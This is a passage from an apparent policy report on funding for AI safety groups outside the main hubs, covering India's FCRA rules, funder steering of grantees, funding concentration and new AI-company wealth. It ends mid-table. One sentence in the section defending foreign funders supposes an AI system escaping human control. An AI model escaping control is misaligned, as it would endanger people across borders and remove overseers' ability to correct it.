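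Critics object most strongly to the loss of property without a court's prior approval. ICNL's *India's FCRA Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) warns that even an administrative delay in renewal could trigger a takeover. It also cites a 2024 review by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against terrorist financing. The review found that India had applied its restrictions to all foreign-funded nonprofits regardless of risk, and had imposed most sanctions for reasons unrelated to terrorism. Narayan's *A Renewed Push for Stringent Funding Restrictions on NGOs* (2026) argues that the Bill threatens freedom of association, although India's Supreme Court has held that charities have no vested right to foreign money.

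The two sides also disagree about legal remedies. The government points out that an organization could appeal the Designated Authority's orders to a district judge and challenge a refused renewal in court. PRS objects that neither the Act nor the Bill provides a specific appeal against a refused renewal, or a hearing before the refusal. A group could still go to court under India's constitution, but a small nonprofit might not have the money or time.

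Opposition from religious groups and political parties delayed the Bill in the spring. On August 12, both houses referred it to a 31-member joint committee (The New Indian Express, *FCRA Bill referred to JPC amid din in both Houses*, 2026). The committee first met on September 18. By mid-November it had held four sittings, according to Nair's *JPC likely to submit FCRA Bill report during Winter Session* (2026). Christian groups wanted the government to withdraw the Bill, while organizations linked to the Hindu nationalist RSS wanted a stronger one. Nair's sources said the government might propose amendments.

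The Bill was still with the committee on December 6, when Law Minister Arjun Meghwal said the Lok Sabha would debate it after the committee finished. According to The New Indian Express' *Lok Sabha will debate FCRA amendment Bill after JPC report* (2026), the committee was expected to report during the winter session. The June rules apply whether or not Parliament passes the Bill.

### How Indian AI safety groups can raise money

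There appears to be no published breakdown of how Indian AI safety groups are funded, so their legal options are clearer than their finances.

| Source of money | Permission under the FCRA | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign grant to an established nonprofit | Registration | Strict spending rules and the risk of losing the certificate |
| Foreign grant to a new nonprofit or an individual's program | Prior permission | A separate application for each grant |
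| Foreign salary, or fees for services | Usually none | The employer or client chooses the work |
| Grant to a public university | None if the university is exempt | The university has to agree to host the work |
| Indian citizens and companies that are not foreign sources | None | A group has to find donors interested in AI safety |

Selling services is probably the easiest way for a small technical team to earn foreign money. The Act excludes fees for work done in the ordinary course of business, so a company in Bengaluru could build tests for a Berkeley nonprofit without registering. But the client must really be buying something. If an American foundation paid the company to run free courses for students and called the payment a fee, the ministry could reasonably treat it as a grant.

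An individual researcher can also work remotely for a foreign organization such as FAR.AI. According to ICNL, pay from an overseas employer does not fall under the FCRA. These jobs support Indian researchers but do not build an Indian organization, and the foreign employer decides what they study.

A university host may be the best route for research that has no buyer. The government has exempted from the Act certain public bodies whose accounts the national auditor must check. This exemption should cover the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading public engineering universities. A private university would normally need its own FCRA registration. Either kind of university could also seek public money through the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

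No Indian AI safety group appears to have publicly reported a refusal, suspension or cancellation under the FCRA. This is only weak evidence that the law does little harm, because some groups may never have applied. The clearest sign of an effect is that some small-grant programs, such as BlueDot's, exclude India regardless of the project. Larger funders have less reason to do so. IANS (2026) quotes India's ambassador Vinay Mohan Kwatra as saying that the FCRA does not stop anyone from accepting research grants. This is true for a registered institute that can wait for its money, but the law is still an obstacle for a new group that needs $5,000 next month.

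### Georgia and Hungary

India's government defends the FCRA by comparing it with laws in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and with the EU's proposed lobbying directive. Those laws mainly require people who work for foreign governments or other foreign interests to disclose that work, and generally don't require charities to get permission before accepting foreign donations. Georgia's recent laws are more similar to the FCRA.

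In 2024 Georgia required nonprofits and media organizations that received more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as pursuing the interests of a foreign power. In April 2025 it passed a foreign agents law with criminal penalties and changed its law on grants so that foreign donors needed government approval, a rule that resembles India's prior permission. An AI safety group in Tbilisi that wanted a few thousand dollars from abroad for meetups would need a political decision in its favor as well as a funder's approval.

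In 2017, Hungary began requiring nonprofits that received more than a set amount from abroad to register and describe themselves as foreign-funded. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the law violated EU rules on the free movement of capital and fundamental rights, and Hungary repealed it in 2021. In late 2023, Hungary created a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate foreign-funded attempts to influence politics. A 2025 bill would have let the authorities restrict the funding of organizations on a government list, but the governing party postponed the vote that June.

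No AI safety group in either country appears to have reported a problem under these laws. There are few such groups, and the governments have mainly targeted independent media, election monitors and human rights organizations. A technical reading group would be an unlikely target, but a policy group that criticized its government's use of AI would be at greater risk. In Hungary, such a group could rely on the 2020 ruling, which protects donations from outside the EU as well as within it, but groups in Georgia and India can't turn to an EU court.

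## Whether foreign money shapes local agendas

Suppose a four-person AI policy group in Nairobi wants to study how the police use facial recognition, but an American foundation wants more work on the loss of human control over AI. If most Kenyan work on AI policy is later about loss of control, critics may conclude that foreign money set the agenda. It could have done so in four ways.

The foundation could pass over the group and fund a Kenyan team that already studies loss of control. It could publish a request for proposals on the subject, and the group could apply because it needs the money. The group could drop its police project before any funder sees it because it guesses that nobody would pay for it. Or the foundation could offer a grant only if the group changes its plans.

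| Route | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Funders choose groups that already agree | A group's views are the same before and after its first grant, while groups with other views stay small |
| RFPs name the subjects | Winners move toward the listed subjects, and similar applicants who lost do not |
| Groups anticipate what funders want | Plans change before any contact with a funder, and staff or early drafts confirm why |
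| Funders set conditions or steer | Letters, minutes or grant agreements record the demand, or a funder leaves after a disagreement |

A foreign funder can change the local debate without changing anyone's mind, by choosing whom to hire. In a country where 20 people work on loss of control and 20 on surveillance, hiring 20 more who already worry about loss of control would increase that side from half of the field to two-thirds. Officials would then hear from it more often.

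### Resource dependence theory

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) sets out the standard theory of how funders gain power over organizations. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) explains its basic idea, that one party has power over another if it controls something the other values and cannot get elsewhere. Coefficient Giving therefore has more power over a group in Cape Town with no other large funder than over one with several others.

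Funders can also depend on the organizations they fund. If a funder sees gaps in the field but receives no good applications to fill them, an experienced team has some room to bargain.

The theory predicts that organizations will protect their freedom with the least restrictive tactic available. The simplest is to find another supplier. More restrictive tactics include forming an alliance, giving the supplier a board seat, and merging with it. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, which is consistent with the theory.

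Much of the original evidence concerned companies, and Davis and Cobb point out that it compared whole industries, which can be misleading. For instance, the 1978 book reported patterns in how competitors shared board members, which American law had banned since 1914. Its industry categories were so broad that they counted drug companies and paint makers as competitors. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) cites Pfeffer on the danger that the theory had become little more than an "appealing metaphor". The theory explains why a group might give in to a funder, but not how often this happens.

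### What happens after a donation

The statistical evidence is better for American companies and the nonprofits they support. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched public comments on proposed US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from large companies' foundations. A donation in the previous year made a nonprofit 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor. According to Chicago Booth, the analysis counted grants as small as $5,000.

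A nonprofit's comments were also most similar to its donor's in the year after a donation, even compared with the same pair's comments at other times. When a donor company and the nonprofit had both commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's language.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may adjust their comments in return for money, or, just as a relevant rule comes up, companies may donate to nonprofits that happen to agree with them. The economists question whether companies could time their gifts so precisely but do not rule it out. Even if companies only fund allies, a regulator who doesn't know about the donation may mistake an ally's comment for independent support.

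Company foundations usually have a commercial interest in the rule, so they are a poor model for most AI safety funders. But the study shows that a nonprofit's public positions can closely follow its funding, and that detecting this requires comparing the same group with and without the money.

RFPs seem to change scientists' work less. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health that each set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumors in children. To isolate the effect of winning, it compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published work closer to the call's subject, but the effect faded after four to five years.

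In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change the direction of their work by 30%. Scientists respond much more to calls for proposals that are close to what they already do, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. A call therefore works partly by attracting people who already work near its topic. Myers adds that targeted research may be worth the extra cost because these calls attract more productive scientists.

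The $4 million figure is probably far too high for a small nonprofit. A founder in Nairobi with three months of funding left may apply to whatever funding call is open, while a biologist with a university post can wait for a more suitable one.

### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

Historical records contain more direct evidence of steering. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) asked why the NAACP, the leading American civil rights organization, turned from fighting lynching to fighting segregated schools. Francis coded the minutes of its board meetings from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence was the main subject every year until 1931, after which discussion of education rose sharply.

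In 1930 the Garland Fund, a small left-wing American foundation, approved a grant to the NAACP for a campaign against segregated education. It was the largest grant the NAACP had ever been offered. Francis argues that the NAACP, short of money and without other large donors, accepted the fund's priorities in place of its own. The fund also held three of the five seats on the committee that oversaw the grant. HistPhil's *Do Foundations Co-opt Civil Rights Organizations?* (2015) describes the NAACP as having "begrudgingly complied" to avoid losing the money.

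In 1922 Charles Garland, who gave the fund its money, told its directors not to use promises or conditions "to control the policy of any group". At first the directors only responded to proposals. By 1923 they were debating whether to choose subjects themselves, and by the end of the decade they were doing so. A funder that promises not to interfere may therefore begin to do so once its board becomes impatient for results.

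Several facts in Witt (2022), *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, complicate this account. The fund's first grant to the NAACP was for its campaign against lynching. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader, sat on the fund's board, so the NAACP was represented on both sides of the negotiation. The directors first considered giving the school campaign more than $300,000, then reduced the amount to $100,000, and after the Wall Street crash paid barely $30,000.

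The NAACP and its lawyers continued the campaign for about 25 years, until the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954. Perhaps a small grant at the right moment redirected a movement. But the money ran out long before the campaign ended, so the lawyers may also have continued because they believed in it.

Some funders restrict the methods grantees use more than the subjects they work on. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the author Kohl-Arenas described private foundations that were interested in the California farm worker movement but would not support strikes, boycotts or unionization. An AI safety funder could similarly pay for research on the dangers of advanced AI but not for protests against the companies building it.

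### Foreign money in Ethiopia

Ethiopia cut off most foreign funding for politically sensitive work in 2009 and restored it ten years later, making it a rare case for studying the effects of both losing and regaining foreign funding. The 2009 law barred groups that received more than 10% of their money from abroad from working in areas such as human rights. *Who Survived?* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2015) found that most local human rights groups disappeared, as did most "briefcase" organizations, which existed largely on paper. The survivors changed how they described themselves or moved to permitted work. According to INCLUDE, ActionAid Ethiopia rewrote a mission statement that had promised to eradicate the "denial of rights".

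ICNL's *From Legal Reform to Institutional Practice* (2026) examines 11 organizations after the 2019 reform. Ten linked the return of foreign money to benefits such as survival, keeping staff or reaching more places. Rights and advocacy groups said they had gone back to their original missions. Service and humanitarian groups mainly used foreign money to expand, and it did not fundamentally change their missions.

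This fits selection better than steering, because the advocacy groups had wanted to do this work before the money returned. But the sample leaves out groups that closed for good, and ICNL campaigns for freer funding laws. The law restricted both the subjects groups could work on and their funding, so it is hard to separate the two effects. The case does show that governments can change a group's agenda at least as forcefully as donors can. India's new rule, which requires groups with foreign funding to choose from 105 permitted purposes, could have a similar effect.

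Research on how American foundations choose grantees abroad also suggests selection matters. *Allocative Failures*, a set of case studies, found that foundations awarded international development grants through personal networks. *International Grantmaking by American Foundations*, which covers 146 countries from 2003 to 2011, found that need, self-interest and US foreign policy goals all influenced where the money went. Neither finding shows whether groups changed their work after they were chosen.

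### What AI safety funders ask for

Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, listed six subjects:

- technical AI governance
- policy development
- the policies of leading AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis and threat modeling

The call excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. The Nairobi group could have proposed a study of international AI governance, but its project on facial recognition would almost certainly have been ineligible. Coefficient said familiarity with its outlook would probably improve an applicant's chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff.

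In its call, Coefficient expected groups applying for general support to have plans that closely matched their past successes. A group that wanted to change direction was supposed to apply for a project grant. This makes it harder for an established group to use general support to move into a fashionable subject, but it also means that a funder's early choices can last a long time.

Successful applicants could also "clarify and evolve the proposal" in discussions with the staff member investigating the grant. These conversations may improve a weak plan, but they also make steering by the funder hardest to see, because an applicant who accepts a suggestion may not know whether refusing it would have lost them the grant. Coefficient has shifted from this RFP toward finding founders itself, so more of the choice of subjects now happens in private.

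Following a funder's interests is also risky because those interests can change. Coefficient Giving stopped accepting proposals on AI for forecasting on February 7, 2026. Eighteen days later it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. A team that had changed direction to suit the call for proposals could have been left without a funder for its new work.

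### Groups with foreign and local money

The groups that Coefficient has funded abroad do work that fits its priorities. Good Ancestors in Australia campaigns for policies to reduce catastrophic risks, which falls under policy development. AI Safety South Africa trains researchers, and the call also covered training programs. Andriushchenko's group in Tübingen studies AI agents, and the closest topic in the call is model testing. Each of the four routes would produce this match, so it isn't evidence for one over the others.

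Comparing foreign-funded groups with locally funded ones is more useful. If foreign money were the only reason people worked on advanced AI, locally funded groups should be working on something else.

| Place | Work with foreign money | Work with local or European money |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Mila's AI safety research, with an Open Philanthropy grant | CIFAR's program, which covers alignment but also fake evidence in courts and linguistic inequality |
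| Germany | Andriushchenko's research on AI agents, with a Coefficient grant | Gorwa's study of the politics of alignment and Hahn's work on reliable reasoning, with European Research Council grants |
| EU policy | The Future Society's work on the AI Act, with several American donors | The Centre for Future Generations' work on advanced AI and other technologies, with mostly Dutch money |

The subjects overlap in all three places. Canada's public program covers a wider range of harms than Coefficient's call, as one would expect from a government that serves many interests. The German researchers with European grants chose their own topics. These few examples come from places with strong universities or many policy groups, so the pattern could be very different in Kenya or India.

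A funder's nationality is also a poor guide to its priorities. Many of the European AI & Society Fund's partners are American, yet its recent grants focus on other harms from AI. American donors fund both sides of the argument about which AI harms matter most, and a funder's beliefs seem to shape its priorities more than its nationality does.

### The influence of training

Some volunteers evidently did not choose AI safety in return for money. AI Safety Berlin's organizers started without funding, and AI Safety India planned its course before it had a donor.

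But money may have influenced them indirectly. Many people first learn about the field through courses developed in the hubs, and Coefficient is a large donor to BlueDot Impact, which runs some of the best-known courses. A student in Warsaw might take one, become sincerely worried about loss of control, and later apply to Coefficient for a grant to work on it. Coefficient would be choosing someone who already agreed with it, but it would also have helped pay for the course that persuaded them.

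This weakens the defense that grantees held their views before they got the grant, though it isn't necessarily bad, because education is supposed to change people's minds. To test that defense, a researcher would have to ask what people believed before the course, not just before the grant.

### Politico's reporting on Washington

The best-known accusation that AI safety money shapes policy concerns an American funder in Washington. Politico made it in 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article about Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped to create. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside almost $3 million for the first group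 of fellows.

Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and, in the spring of 2023, more than $15 million to the think tank RAND for work on AI and biological risks. Critics told Politico that this network was drawing Congress away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said reaching students early was "a smart move" for the movement, because views formed then "get locked in place for a long time".

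The critics also suspected a commercial motive. Some experts in the network wanted the government to license advanced AI development. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, thought licensing would protect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz said any returns would go to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the big companies most.

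The companies did not agree on licensing either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported it, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners". This counts against the theory that the network was simply carrying out Anthropic's wishes, though it does not rule out a conflict of interest.

Most of the evidence in the article suggests that funders selected people who already shared their views. Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks. However, a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity and did not require a particular worldview. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, circulated a licensing proposal in the same month that RAND received $5.5 million for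 AI research. RAND said the money did not affect its recommendations. Alstott and RAND's chief executive were already prominent in effective altruism, so Open Philanthropy may not have needed to persuade them.

Both sides have since found more money. Coefficient's policy team directed over $140 million in 2025. Humanity AI, the coalition that includes the MacArthur Foundation, plans to spend an average of at least $100 million a year, largely on subjects closer to the critics' concerns. The critics' side is therefore no longer as badly outspent as Raji described in 2023.

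### Independence policies

The think tanks in the Politico article all said their donors did not control their work. RAND cited strict guidelines against funders influencing its analysis. CSET said it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, although Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of its money. The Center for a New American Security, another grantee, said it takes no institutional positions and accepts money only for purposes that fit its mission.

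These policies forbid funders from changing a report's conclusions, but they do little about which organizations funders choose to support or how grantees anticipate what funders want. CSET could write every report independently and still hesitate to propose a project that its main donor would dislike. Some of its researchers did emphasize present-day harms, which is modest evidence that the policy worked. Stronger evidence would be a grantee publicly opposing its main funder on an important question and still having its grant renewed.

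A four-person group would find such a policy harder to follow. Losing one donor might force the Nairobi group to close, while RAND could continue. For a small organization, a second funder or a year of reserves probably protects its independence better than a written promise. Even then, silence would be as hard to detect as it is among the AI Office's contractors.

### The case for the funders

Defenders of foreign funding can argue that the risks of AI cross borders. An AI system built in California that escaped human control could also endanger Kenya. An American funder that pays a Kenyan researcher to study this danger is therefore not necessarily imposing a foreign problem.

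But a country with few researchers must still decide how many of them should work on a shared risk. Kenya may have few people able to advise its government on AI, and it might reasonably want some of them to study policing or jobs. Coefficient has started to fund work closer to these concerns. In June 2026 it opened a separate call on how advanced AI could affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). Mousa asked for measurable improvements in people's health and economic outcomes in the announcement, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026). The call's budget of $10 million to $30 million equals 1% to 3% of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety this year.

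Another reply is that industry spends more. In Brussels this is clearly true of lobbying, where the largest technology companies each declare at least ten times what the Future of Life Institute spends. In Washington, it depends on which spending is counted. At their rate for April to June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together would spend about $12.7 million a year on federal lobbying, less than a tenth of what Coefficient's policy team directed in 2025. This comparison overstates Coefficient's relative spending on policy influence, because its money also pays for research and training, some of it in other countries, and the companies have other ways to influence policy. Still, by at least one measure, AI safety philanthropy is no longer a small counterweight to the AI companies.

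### How far the evidence goes

Selection is the best-supported of the four routes. Funders publish the subjects they fund, and they say that they rely on networks and look for people to fill particular gaps. Selection is enough to change which views governments hear, especially in a country with few other sources of money. Requests for proposals probably also move some groups toward the listed subjects, but the best evidence for this comes from American biologists.

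The evidence for anticipation and steering in AI safety is much weaker. The NAACP's records show that a funder can redirect a group that has few alternatives, and many AI safety groups outside the hubs are in that position. But Francis could document the pressure only because both organizations' letters and minutes survived in archives. A small group today has little reason to publish a disagreement with the funder that pays its salaries, so the lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that such pressure is absent.

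Funders already have the records needed for a better test. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted applications, and many of the 101 were presumably close in quality. A researcher could compare what the winners and the 41 unsuccessful finalists had published before they applied with what they were working on two years later. If only the winners had changed subject, the funding would have shaped their agenda, but if neither group had, the project would mainly have selected people for work they were already doing.

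## How long these organizations can last on their funding

The hypothetical euro-area nonprofit could operate for six months with no income if it had €150,000 in the bank. But a group with several funders rarely loses all of them at once. It is more likely to lose its largest funder, and how long it can then operate depends on how much of its income that funder supplied.

### Measuring dependence on a few funders

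Suppose the group gets 70% of its €300,000 a year from one foundation, 20% from another and 10% from a third. It has three funders on paper but depends mostly on one. The effective number of funders takes this into account:

**Effective number of funders = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared income shares)**

The squares of the funding shares (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) add up to 0.54. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the group about 1.9 effective funders, whereas three equal funders would give exactly 3. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is.

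If the largest foundation stopped funding the group, the group would lose €17,500 a month. The group's €150,000 would cover that loss for 8.6 months, assuming the other funders kept paying and costs stayed the same.

| Income shares | Effective number of funders | Monthly loss if the largest leaves | Months the €150,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | €25,000 | 6.0 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 1.9 | €17,500 | 8.6 |
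| 50%, 30%, 20% | 2.6 | €12,500 | 12.0 |
| Three equal shares | 3.0 | €8,333 | 18.0 |
| Five equal shares | 5.0 | €5,000 | 30.0 |

A responsible board would keep enough money to pay staff during their notice periods and settle the last bills. If the group sets aside two months' costs for this, the remaining €100,000 lasts 5.7 months, about as long as many replacement grants take to obtain.

| Possible replacement | Usual wait | Would it arrive within 5.7 months? |
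|---|---|---|
| BlueDot seed grant | About four weeks for a decision | Yes, but an average grant covers only a third of the yearly gap |
| Coefficient grant | Two and a half to five months | Usually, if the first application succeeds |
| Lightcone Commons | About three to six months, or longer abroad | Perhaps |
| Full Survival and Flourishing Fund round | Six to eight months | Only as an advance |
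| European Research Council Starting Grant | More than 14 months | No |

The Future Society in Boston is one of the few groups that publish enough to calculate their effective number of contributors. For 2023 the number was about 4.2, based on the contributors it declared and counting all its small sources as one. Its largest contributor supplied €62,500 a month. The EU register does not include reserves, so an outsider cannot work out how long the group would last without that contributor.

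The effective number overstates how many independent sources of money a group has when some of its funders share a donor. If one household funded the invented group's two largest foundations, the real shares would be 90% and 10%, and the effective number would fall to 1.2. This can happen in practice, since Dustin Moskovitz's money reaches groups through at least three funders.

### Apart Research's emergency appeal

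Apart Research, based in Copenhagen, runs weekend research contests and supports new researchers who work remotely around the world. In its 2025 funding request, it warned that its momentum would stop in June without immediate funding. It asked for $954,800 to keep eight staff for about a year. Pay accounted for $691,200, program costs for $156,000, and indirect costs and its fiscal sponsor for $107,600.

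A past donor asked on a public forum why an organization of Apart Research's size had no cash reserve. Apart replied in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* that it had many funders but few for its core costs. Foundations and companies readily paid for specific research projects, and dozens of partners sponsored its events, but core funding for its training work came mostly from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

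Apart had been confident of another Long-Term Future Fund grant because it had exceeded the goals of the last one. According to Apart, the person handling the application ranked it second among their grants, but the fund was short of money and rejected it because of the size of the request. Apart had also expanded, assuming its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024.

Apart's list of lessons includes spending more time in San Francisco and London. Funders usually raised their doubts after they had decided, when Apart could no longer answer them. Apart also wanted donors from outside AI safety, but expected that persuading them would take about two years, far longer than it could wait.

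Apart survived, possibly with fewer staff. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* lists a headcount of four to eight in November 2025 and $619,921 in total funding raised by that July. Apart had described several general grants of $90,000 to $400,000, so this total looks too low for its whole history and may be only what the appeal raised. If so, it would have covered nearly eight months of the planned budget. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI* describes an organization working at full capacity and seeking donations of $1,000 to $12,500. In 2026 Founders Pledge gave Apart $200,000 for work on manipulation for the EU's AI Office.

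An effective number based on all of Apart's income would have looked healthy. A group in this position should calculate this number separately for core funding, because it cannot use a research grant to pay a course organizer.

### Groups that closed or shrank

AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, used to run a program of advice, coaching and news for people entering the field. The program ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, the charity's head, JJ Hepburn, announced an indefinite pause and gave burnout as another reason. By then, Hepburn would not have wanted to run the program through another round of fundraising, even with full funding. The charity continued to support other projects, and Hepburn later started Ashgro, Apart's fiscal sponsor.

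A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the fund had delayed its decision because it was short of money. An individual donor who could have paid for a whole year had hesitated for weeks, assuming that the delay meant the fund had doubts about the program. The program therefore lost two possible sources of money because of one funder's silence. The effective number of funders does not reflect this link, because its calculation assumes that funders decide independently.

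The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, closed on April 16, 2024. Its funders included Elon Musk. According to 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*, the institute blamed growing administrative obstacles within the philosophy faculty. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

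A university can protect a team from late payments, but it can also stop the team from accepting donations, no matter how many funders are willing to give.

Forethought, also in Oxford, started fundraising much earlier than Apart did. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reported enough money to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026. It asked for $2.4 million to extend that to June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well. Forethought had about a year to raise the money, which left time to approach other funders if one or two refused.

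These cases overrepresent groups that explain their problems in public, and being outside the hubs did not always cause those problems. *Arkose is closing* attributes the nonprofit's closure to a lack of funding. Arkose had held one-on-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals, and 78% of them said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, which suggests that good feedback from users does not guarantee funding.

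### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and had committed about $160 million by September. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants.

Some people had left their jobs to start organizations when this money became available. After the collapse, more groups competed for fewer grants. Open Philanthropy, the most obvious alternative, paused most new commitments in the same fields while it reassessed its plans. A group that had assumed the two funders were independent could have lost one and had to wait for the other.

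Groups that had already received FTX money risked having the bankruptcy estate demand it back. AI Safety Camp, an online research program, set aside some of its FTX money for this reason. *Funding case AI Safety Camp* reports that the program froze a year's salary for three staff and lost its operations coordinator. The organizers said they would either run a tenth edition or suspend the program indefinitely, depending on donations. The tenth edition went ahead.

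The camp's online format helped it survive, because it had no venue or flights to pay for and participants could keep their jobs. A research group with a lease and full-time staff could not have cut its costs so easily. The collapse may also have hurt AI Safety Support indirectly, since the Long-Term Future Fund's shortage came the following year.

### New money from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies' rising value could bring far more money into philanthropy than FTX did. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year, about 0.02% of the stake's value.

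The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over the past eight months and has already paid hundreds of millions of that. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced plans to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead". Resilience includes research on keeping AI models under human control, but also work on pandemics, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI.

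The OpenAI Foundation's largest published list of recipients this year, *Supporting Communities* (2026), includes 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million in unrestricted grants. All are in the United States, and they provide community services, arts and local journalism.

Anthropic's employees and founders may become an even larger source. The company listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three separate sources of donations:

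| Source | Approximate value | When it could give |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Mostly up to a year after the listing; timing undecided |

The founders' pledges are not legally binding. The values also move with the share price. Between Thursday, November 19, and the following Monday, the estimated value of the other two sources fell by $12 billion, more than six times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in all of 2026.

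Even after employees can sell or give away their shares, they may put them in donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for making grants. Many will also support other causes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) includes interviews with anti-poverty and wild-animal charities that are preparing for the money but not counting on it. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, forecasts about $40 billion a year in new giving from AI wealth, but that figure covers all of philanthropy.

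If the invented nonprofit's largest funder left in early December 2026, the nonprofit would have to start closing down in late May 2027. The restriction on most employees' shares could last until May 17, which would leave a donor little more than a week to find the group, check it and send the money abroad.

### Whether the money has reached groups abroad

Teams in Tübingen and Montreal have probably already received some AI company money through the Alignment Project, which OpenAI helped to fund. The project has so many backers that it is impossible to say which of them funded which team.

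OpenAI has also directly funded policy research abroad, with grants to organizations in Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). One recipient, the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, will study how Europe shares the economic gains from AI, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*. These grants show that an AI company can find and fund groups far from California, but they mainly support research on the economy and society, not catastrophic risk.

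Investors' wealth reaches these organizations less visibly, through donors that bought early stakes in Anthropic, such as Moskovitz and Macroscopic Ventures. Astralis partnered with Macroscopic on its call for work on middle powers.

Anthropic's founders and staff hold new wealth, but no grant from it to an AI safety group outside the Bay Area and London has been publicly reported yet. Anthropic itself has pledged $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. The first recipients include a food bank and a winter shelter, so this is ordinary local charity, but it is another example of donors giving first in their own area.

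### The conflict of interest

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market values. For example, a group in Berlin might test an Anthropic model and find a serious fault. If publishing the result lowered Anthropic's share price, it would also reduce the wealth of donors who might renew the group's grant. The group's staff would know this even if the donors never mentioned it.

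Astralis Foundation hopes that middle powers will supply independent evaluators of AI. Evaluators funded through its call could face this problem if its partner, Macroscopic, still holds Anthropic shares.

Donors may have more influence over which groups get funded than over individual findings. People who became rich at an AI company probably think it is reasonable to build advanced AI carefully. They are likely to find technical safety research more appealing than a campaign to stop the company. PauseAI could be completely honest about its views and still have little chance of getting money from these donors.

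AI wealth also makes funders less independent of one another. If a fall in AI shares made all three of the invented group's foundations give less, the group would effectively have one funder instead of 1.9. In 2025 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. This reduces their private interest in the company's success, but the amount available for grants may still depend on Anthropic's share price.

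The main reply is that refusing the money would leave important work undone. A group in Nairobi that refused every donor who owns shares in AI companies might have nobody else to ask. Its refusal would not make those companies any safer, while a good test or a well-informed official might.

This reply is convincing for an introductory course or research on methods that any company can use. It is weaker for a group that judges particular companies, because its work is useful only if people trust its independence. Such a group could accept only cash paid in advance, publish the donor's shareholdings, and limit how much of its income comes from people connected to any one company. A four-person group might not be able to meet those conditions and still pay its staff.

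### Ways to last longer

The five usual remedies would cost the invented nonprofit very different amounts.

| Remedy | What it would take | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
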